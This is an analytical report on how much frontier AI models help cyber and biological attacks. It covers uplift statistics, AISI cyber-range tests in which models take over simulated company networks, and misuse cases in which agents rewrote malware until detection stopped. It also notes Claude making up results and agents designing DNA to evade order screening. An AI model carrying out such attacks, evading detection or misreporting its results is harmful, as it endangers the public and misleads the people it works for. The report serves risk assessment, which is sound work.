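Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that models made success "almost five times more likely", while CSIS kept the word "odds". Transformer's wording is close to the truth only if hardly anyone in the internet group succeeded. If half of them did, the model made success about 1.6 times as likely.

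The absolute difference is the most useful of the three measures for judging danger, because expected harm depends on the number of extra successes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If a study reports both success rates, readers can calculate all three measures.

The word "uplift" is confusing because organisations use it differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, some use it for any improvement in human performance due to AI, and others only for help with serious harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, a comparison that involves no human participants.

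### Compared with what?

Suppose 10% of people complete a task with a search engine, 15% with a model from 2023, and 30% with a rival company's current model. If 30% also complete it with a new model, the new model's uplift can correctly be reported as 20 percentage points over the search engine, 15 over the 2023 model, or zero over the rival's model.

Companies have not agreed on which of these baselines to use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 published safety frameworks and found that at least six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI justified the comparison by arguing that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally capable model is available without them.

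The reasoning is sound for a single release, if the facts are right. But Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can reliably judge a rival's model and its safeguards from outside. A second unprotected model can also add to the danger by reaching more users or by letting an attacker combine the two.

Comparing each new model only with the best one already available can hide a large change over many releases. If the success rate starts at 10% and each new model raises it by two points, it reaches 30% after ten releases, even though no single model provided more than two points of uplift. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this outcome and asks developers to state whether their baseline includes modern AI. Open-weight models make the problem worse, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025),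 because a company cannot withdraw them once people have downloaded them, as it can with a model it hosts.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* bases the amount of testing on how a release compares with the best closed models. Releases that surpass them would get the most intensive checks, and releases well below them only light ones. This saves effort where a model adds little, but if the best closed models are already dangerous, a model well below them could be too. Governments therefore need both a comparison with technology from before modern AI, which shows how far the total help available to attackers has risen, and a comparison with current rivals, which shows what one more release would change.

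### Success in five steps

Most serious attacks need several things to go right. Take a task with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, where the attacker gets one try and the steps are independent. The chance that the whole task succeeds is

0.5⁵ = 3.1%.

Now suppose that a model raises the chance of success at one step from 50% to 90%. A test of that step alone would show a large gain, but the whole task would succeed only 0.9 × 0.5⁴ = 5.6% of the time. Even perfect help with one step would only double the original figure, to 6.3%. If the model instead made a smaller improvement to every step, raising each to 70%, the chance would be 0.7⁵ = 16.8%, more than five times the original.

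A model's high score on one step of an attack matters more when that step was the obstacle. If four steps each succeed 90% of the time and the fifth only 1%, the attack succeeds 0.7% of the time. Raising the fifth to 50% brings the total to 33%. This is why CSIS wants tests to begin with a particular attacker, what that attacker already has, and which bottleneck the model would remove. If the 1% step is obtaining a rare material and the model cannot help with it, raising the other four from 50% to 90% multiplies the chance of success by about ten but still leaves it below 1%.

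If an attacker can try each 50% step up to three times, the chance of completing a step rises to 87.5%, and the chance of completing all five rises to 51%. This assumes that failed attempts use few resources and that nobody notices them. Real steps are also seldom independent, since a person who is good at one is often good at the next. The example shows how steps combine, but its probabilities are not estimates for a real attack.

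### A threshold for uplift

Two proposals from 2026 are meant to connect test results more closely with real risk. One, published in July by researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). It sets in advance who may take part, which stages of an attack the test covers, and how much improvement counts as "material".

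The study tried this method with 527 participants who had little or no training in the relevant science. Each wrote a plan for a fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plot. One group used a search engine and another used an unreleased model. A third used the search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. This design separates help in making a plan from scratch ("generative" uplift) from help in improving an existing one ("revisionist" uplift). Experts who did not know which plans had involved the model rated each stage of a plan as if the earlier stages had succeeded, then rated the plan as a whole.

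The model was judged to provide material uplift if some rating rose by at least 10% of its scale, with statistical significance, for both kinds of help. Only the radiological plans met this criterion. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filter, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better in 69% of the chemical plans, yet the plans showed no material uplift over those written with a search engine. Testing the model's answers alone would have caused alarm. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models can now be expected to give expert-level instruction, and that this is little indication of how much more they let people do.

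The 10% rule works badly for the five-step example, however. If a model raises the chance of success at every step from 50% to 59%, the chance of overall success more than doubles, from 3.1% to 7.1%. This would not count as uplift under the rule, because neither any single step nor the whole plan has gained 10 points. Raising one step from 50% to 90% could easily count, although the overall chance would then be only 5.6%. Requiring both kinds of uplift has a similar problem, since a model that only helps people start from nothing may still be dangerous.

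Gupta and colleagues separately checked the plans' reliability, using cut-offs based on records of past plots. Attackers used an agent in 214 of 387 chemical plots, about 55%, so experts had to give the chemical plans at least a 55% chance of getting that far. Attackers used one in only three of 42 radiological plots, so the cut-off for the radiological plans was 7%. The radiological plans scored 23% and passed, while the chemical plans scored 11% and failed. Both would have passed with a common cut-off of 10%. The cut-offs show how the plans compare with past attackers, not how much danger society should accept.

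Nobody carried out the plans, so the success rates are experts' guesses based on reading them. Participants also worked in sessions of a few hours, while a real attacker might have months. The framework improves on tests of a model's answers by measuring what a beginner can plan with the model's help, but it doesn't measure whether the beginner could carry out the plan.

### Specifying the attacker

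The second proposal appeared in August and began as Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University. Its premise is that an uplift figure means little unless we know whose ability went up. Zhang read the safety policies of 12 developers and found that many described the attacker vaguely or not at all. The start-up Magic was unusually exact, describing the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker. More broadly, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

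Zhang would have developers describe each attacker by six attributes, each with four or five levels:

- skill with AI
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisation
- equipment and other infrastructure
- money
- time

Testers then design the test around the profile. For a lone graduate researcher in microbiology who has a university laboratory and several months, they should recruit people with similar training and see whether the model helps them plan. For a five-person criminal gang with money but little knowledge of its target, they should test whether the model can quickly supply that knowledge. A label such as "moderately capable actor" could describe either attacker, so it is too vague to guide the choice of test.

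This would show when two companies have measured different things, but not which attackers to worry about. The levels combine into 12,500 attacker profiles, and a company could choose the ones its model is least likely to help. Some levels also rest on weak data. Zhang based the levels for time partly on terrorists' planning periods, which were available for 272 of 1,360 cases, and partly on how long hackers stay inside a network before anyone detects them, which is a different phase of an attack from planning. The proposal also doesn't include a trial showing that tests built on these profiles predict harm any better.

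Combined, the two proposals would measure how much a model improves the plans of a clearly described attacker, but not the number of attempts or the loss per success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* includes these by having experts estimate how a given benchmark score would change each part of an attack scenario. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does this for specified groups and targets, such as a ransomware gang and a small company, after estimating the risk without AI. Experts still have to judge how a score translates into risk, but their judgements are now written down so that others can dispute them.

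### What testers can publish

A full account of a weapons-related model test could help an attacker, so AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. This secrecy prevents other researchers from checking whether a test was too easy or whether the testers drew out the model's full ability. A company can also cite security as an excuse for being vague for other reasons.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* proposes that companies give the results of both kinds of test to approved government bodies, with minimum standards for what they tell the public. Zhang suggests a public registry, with dangerous details removed, where developers would describe the attacker before knowing the results, much as medical researchers register trials. This would make it harder for developers to choose an attacker afterwards to suit the results. Someone with access to the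 withheld material would still have to check that the test was sound.

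## How much do frontier models add to cyberattacks?

Most attacks on an organisation's computers go through similar stages. The attackers pick targets and look for systems they can reach from the internet. They get in by exploiting a flaw, using a stolen password or deceiving an employee. They then move from the first machine to others, gathering passwords and permissions, until they reach data worth taking. They copy it out, sort it, and use it for spying, sale or extortion. They also need someone to write and maintain their tools, including malware that security software doesn't recognise.

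A model can help at every stage of a cyberattack. Finding unknown flaws gets the most attention because it used to take rare skill, but many intruders break in without doing so. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with exploits against public-facing applications, phishing messages, misuse of valid accounts, or exploits against remote services, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Much of the work comes after entry, when intruders have to make sense of an unfamiliar network and go through what they find. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), AI adds more risk across the whole attack chain than through new exploits alone. That fits the earlier five-step example, where modest gains at every step added up.

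### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company held the model back largely because it could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into working building blocks for an attack, then combine the blocks into a complete attack.

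Anthropic instead offered the model for defensive work to organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, and the company has since divided the programme into three tiers of vetted access. According to a footnote in the system card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require any of this. Anthropic's managers withheld Mythos Preview on their own judgement rather than because it had crossed a threshold they had set in advance.

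In AISI's independent tests, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025.

These exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also used a cyber range called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial plant, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones.

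The simulated company was an easy target because it had no security staff or defensive software, the model started with access to the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but that it was not yet known how it would do against well-defended ones.

Defenders had only a short head start. About three weeks after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level exercises, while Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, slightly below its April score.

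Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts sceptics' argument that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 matched it on many tests and was released without catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is evidence against the idea that releasing such a model means immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because companies put safeguards on public models and attackers need time to build a new tool into their work.

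### Longer and longer tasks

AISI also tracks progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that it completes with a given reliability, usually 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word) so that it can compare old models with new ones.

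In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the later one. METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software engineering, has data that imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, so the cyber trend is probably not specific to AISI's tasks.

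Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above both trend lines, and the test could no longer measure them. It has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the token limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. A version of Mythos Preview from later in its training also finished both cyber ranges, The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, so a government that tests a model only at release can miss a jump in ability.

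The horizon is not a forecast, and some tasks that are quick for people are hard for models. But the trend doesn't depend on any one model, since the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out.

### A network with better defences

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The company's corporate, management and research systems are administered separately, its machines have automated protection, and its internal traffic is encrypted or signed. Unlike in The Last Ones, where AISI had planted a chain of weaknesses for the model to find, it planted none in Zero Energy.

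AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research systems in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in a row are too many to be luck, but they don't prove perfect reliability, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of the same result. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

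The models also formed hypotheses about how a protected service behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Nobody was watching the network, so the models didn't have to hide from a security team or outpace it. One Windows protection was off because it worked badly with the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was also small and entirely on-premises, whereas most organisations now use cloud services. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the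 simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks in their current state on their own.

In Zero Energy, AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker. But each run cost $168, so someone with an unrestricted copy of the model could attack 60 such networks for about $10,000. When estimating the risk of misuse, that cost affects the number of attempts as much as the success rate.

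### What spies and criminals have done

The cases that companies report involve weaker models than the ones AISI tested in December. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how a group used Claude to target about 30 organisations and break into a few of them. Anthropic believed the group was working for the Chinese state, and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. Claude also made up some results, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work.

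By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, partly because anyone can now download software that coordinates AI agents to carry out an attack. In these cases, which date from December 2025 to August 2026, the attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or on Fable, the public version of Mythos with stronger safeguards.

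In one case, a Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian or European government bodies and companies that supply military drones. The group used Claude to build its tools, run its phishing campaigns, carry out parts of the break-ins and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected a piece of its malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product stopped detecting it. The human operators intervened mostly to adjust these automated routines.

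The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built, which revealed its suppliers and an unannounced product. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

The criminals in the other case were less selective. Anthropic suspects that they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One, a French speaker, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and access keys that programmers had left inside. Another broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That operation also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from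 over 40 companies in roughly 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another break-in, the attackers used one token stolen from a developer to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

The affiliates also stole AI access keys from their victims, then used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under the owner's name.

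### What Anthropic saw and what it inferred

Anthropic describes uplift in these cases by speed, scale and depth. Speed is how fast an operation moves, as in the three-hour takeover. Scale is how many victims an attacker can handle at once. Depth is roughly how far the attacker gets into each victim's systems and how much use they can make of what they find there. The work on the drone software is an example of depth, since without engineering help a thief might have stolen the files but understood little of them.

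Anthropic could observe what the attackers asked Claude to do and much of what happened as a result, but it had no comparison with the same people working without AI. Its claim that such campaigns would have required "many skilled operators" a year earlier is therefore an informed judgement rather than a measurement. Anthropic also chose these cases as its most notable and novel, so they do not represent ordinary misuse.

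The judgement is more convincing for some attackers than for others. Midnight Blizzard broke into several US government departments in 2020 through the software company SolarWinds, before any of these models existed. If Anthropic has identified the group correctly, Claude probably saved it a lot of work but did not give it the ability to spy on governments. Anthropic also says that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them. ShinyHunters was also stealing data on a large scale without this kind of help. But agents did almost all of the 34-hour operation, which hit many victims quickly and would otherwise have needed more people or more time.

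A third case is the strongest evidence that AI can replace a team. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations in Europe, and got into at least 14 of them. With Claude's help, the activist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and used it successfully on at least four sites. The activist also built a search engine, containing tens of millions of rows of leaked data, to expose people connected with a political movement. One person could conceivably have done all this without AI, but hardly in the month or so the campaign lasted.

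Evidence from outside the AI companies suggests that AI adds more speed and scale than skill to cyberattacks. The NCSC saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, as Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The agency attributed this largely to free attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. It said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the change is that weaknesses that went unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes.

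Anthropic's account of amateurs running sophisticated attacks seems to conflict with the NCSC's because the two cover different incidents. Anthropic selected remarkable cases, while the NCSC described the usual range of incidents that British organisations report. Even Anthropic found that the attackers in its cases relied on familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched equipment, though these methods now took less effort.

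### Who gains, attackers or defenders?

Defenders have some advantages. They can examine their own source code, use the best models before the public can, and protect every user with a single fix. A well-organised software maker can make hundreds of fixes in a month, as Mozilla did when it made 423.

The argument that attackers have the advantage rests on what happens after someone writes a fix. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, makes the usual point that defenders must patch everything, while an attacker needs only one success. Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw, since they can compare the old program with the new one. Anthropic lists racing to exploit newly patched flaws as a common method of opportunistic criminals.

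A simple model shows why timing matters so much. Suppose half of the systems that are still exposed install a fix in every period of length h. If attackers have a working exploit at time t after the fix appears, the share of systems still open to them is

exposed share = 2^(−t/h).

If h is a week and attackers also need a week, they find half of the systems open. If AI cuts their time to a day, they find 91% open. If defenders also cut h to a day, the share falls back to 50%, but attackers who need only six hours would still find 84% open. In 2025 the NCSC warned that the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation had already shrunk to days and might shrink to hours, according to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure*. By December 2026 the agency was telling organisations to fix flaws within hours.

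Better models help defenders most before a flaw becomes public, and help attackers most after a fix is published but before users install it. Large software companies and cloud services should benefit overall, because they can update their own systems in a day. A small hospital gains little from a model that finds flaws if nobody can update its old machines.

### The PHP emergency

Security researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to audit PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. They found two critical flaws and reported them to PHP's maintainers, who released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

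Word of the flaws leaked early. Many website owners feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before sites were fixed, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had exploited decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, SC Media UK found in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

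Defenders were ahead of attackers at first, because researchers using AI found the flaws and the maintainers fixed them before any known attack. However, large organisations had to restrict their own services to be safe, and five days without a known attack is a short period. If half of the exposed sites updated each week, about 61% would still have been vulnerable on 26 October. Some intrusions may also have gone undetected so far.

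Like Google's zero-day, the case can't show what would have happened without AI, but it supports the narrower point that an early leak removes much of the advantage of finding a flaw first, because attackers can start work before anyone has a fix to install. That advantage also shrinks when the flaw is in something harder to replace than one program, such as an encryption method. The New York Times reported in December that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

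### Which attackers gain most

States already had skilled people, and AI lets those people work faster and do more. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase the "speed, scale and efficiency" of their work. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, named China as the country best placed to use AI against British infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Even if AI gives an intelligence service only a small uplift, that service could do more damage in absolute terms than any other attacker.

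Small criminal groups and lone operators with some technical knowledge seem to gain the most relative to what they could do before. They know what a stolen key can be used for and how to sell data, but they used to lack the time and the range of specialist skills to attack dozens of organisations at once. Agents supply both. In another of Anthropic's cases, a group that included two Chinese undergraduates set up a system that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group already had some experience, as one of the two students had interned at a security company.

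There is little evidence on how much frontier models help people with no technical knowledge carry out cyberattacks. None of the published cases clearly involves such a person, and the tests on cyber ranges don't include a human. Someone with no experience would still have to choose a target, get an unrestricted model, avoid arrest and turn stolen data into money. Anthropic found that attackers kept control of choosing targets and making money even in the most automated cases it studied.

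As attacks take less effort, the victims also change. When each attempt needed a skilled person's time, a small firm with little to steal was hardly worth attacking. Anthropic expects attackers to go after more such targets, with less attention to each. These targets commonly have the weaknesses the NCSC describes, such as easily guessed passwords and forgotten systems open to the internet.

Most criminals don't yet have anything like GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (The Decoder, *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*). The lag was shorter on single tasks than on whole networks, where AISI had fewer tests. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open models with abilities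 comparable to Astra's during 2027.

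## How much do frontier models add to biological threats?

Researchers can test a whole cyberattack by having an AI agent attack a simulated company network, but they can't ethically ask volunteers to make a biological weapon. They instead use exam questions, written plans, and laboratory exercises with harmless materials, each of which leaves out something a real attacker would have to do.

Companies that test models for biological risk mostly consider two kinds of attacker. One is a novice with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, who wants to produce a pathogen or toxin that others have made before and might use a model in place of a teacher. The other is a skilled, well-funded team that wants to make something new and, without a model's help, would have to recruit one of a few leading specialists. There are few such teams and a great many potential novices, but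 each novice has very little chance of success, less than a team has. A model could help either group a lot without helping the other much.

### Tacit knowledge

Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn only by practice and can't fully write down. An experienced biologist can often see that a dish of cells is unhealthy but would struggle to explain how. If a lack of such skill stops most would-be attackers, a model that answers questions in text should add little to the threat.

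The usual historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s. It had money, laboratories and members with scientific training. Members released their preparations in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. The cult's chemical programme was deadlier, and in 1995 its members killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin.

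Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons shows that money and degrees are not enough, but a lack of practical skill was only part of the cause. The anthrax that the cult sprayed from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 was a vaccine strain, practically harmless to people. This was a problem of knowledge rather than technique, and a well-informed adviser might have noticed it. The case therefore leaves open how much a good adviser, human or machine, would have helped the cult.

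### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest test of whether models help novices with laboratory work is a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and had 39 four-hour sessions.

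The volunteers attempted five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions and nobody to ask. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure, which Hong and colleagues chose before the trial began, was how many people completed the three core tasks in the sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) did so.

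The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. Its success rate was higher on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed 21 of them.

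### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people completed the core sequence, too few to distinguish a model that makes no difference from one that doubles the success rate. If two more people in the AI group and two fewer in the internet group had finished, the success rates would have been 7.8% and 3.9%, suggesting that AI doubles a novice's chances.

A trial of this size can also miss a real effect by chance. If AI doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, the AI group would still have fewer completions than the internet group about one time in twelve. Hong and colleagues observed a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

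The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would, while a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

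Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this interval.) They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. They estimated that AI made success on the core sequence 1.32 times as likely, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 8.7%.

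The researchers turned to this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one they had planned. Still, it suggests that mid-2025 models are more likely to give novices a modest benefit than none, and unlikely to give them a threefold one.

### The same month, at a desk

In February 2026, the same month as the Active Site paper, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based work. The study gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between using several leading models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, used only one of the two throughout.

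With AI, the novices' accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports it as "4.16 times more accurate".

| Test | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Laboratory: growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
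| Computer: Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Computer: Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Computer: long virology design task | 53.4% | 58.2% |

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices with AI outscored expert virologists without it, who averaged 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, because people didn't always ask the right question or accept the right answer.

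### Explaining the gap

A novice can pass a computer-based test by submitting what a model wrote, but in a laboratory they also have to carry out the procedure correctly. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see things done. People who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models helped, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

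Tacit knowledge is only part of the explanation. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find growing cells difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet more than half of those without AI succeeded, and AI also seemed to help most with this task. The AI group had more trouble assembling DNA because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, which are factual errors that a better model could avoid.

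One exception in the computer-based study was the long virology design task, where AI made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, which left less to find. If so, much of the benefit on other tests may have come from finding information rather than reasoning about it. This explanation is tentative because missing instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the task.

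Machines may also take over some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that require both biology and programming, including writing code for a laboratory robot and designing DNA to get past order screening. Every agent outperformed the median human expert on all three. In laboratory checks, a robot running one model's code assembled DNA with the expected sequences. A novice using a robot needs less manual skill, but someone still has to buy the robot, supply it and notice when it goes wrong.

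### Trials with newer models

The best models in both February studies were released in 2025. Trials with later models have mostly tested how well people plan, and the results vary with the measure. AISI's earlier study of virus protocols found a large gain for non-experts, while Amazon's trial found no material uplift for biological plans.

Anthropic ran a virology uplift trial before announcing Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card, the control group scored 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Mythos Preview working as an agent scored 0.68. Participants helped by Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those helped by the older Opus 4.6. That is a large improvement between two models released close together, but 4.3 critical failures is still a lot when one might be enough to ruin an attempt.

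Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either a pre-release version of the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial cannot support so firm a conclusion, because it had few participants, one of them with very unusual results, and no statistically significant finding. Failing to find a difference between two models is also weak evidence that neither helps.

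### Generalists against specialists

The most detailed evidence on skilled teams is in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In June 2026 Anthropic described an exercise with Mythos 5 that tested whether AI could make up for missing expertise. The exercise paired six biologists with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. All six biologists had doctorates; three specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists.

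Two of the generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic considered this among its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 could replace rare expertise in developing new weapons.

The exercise was too small to show that generalists with AI are better than specialists with AI. If the two groups were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five. Every pair also had the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The model may have closed a large gap, or 16 hours of planning on paper may be too short for deep expertise to matter.

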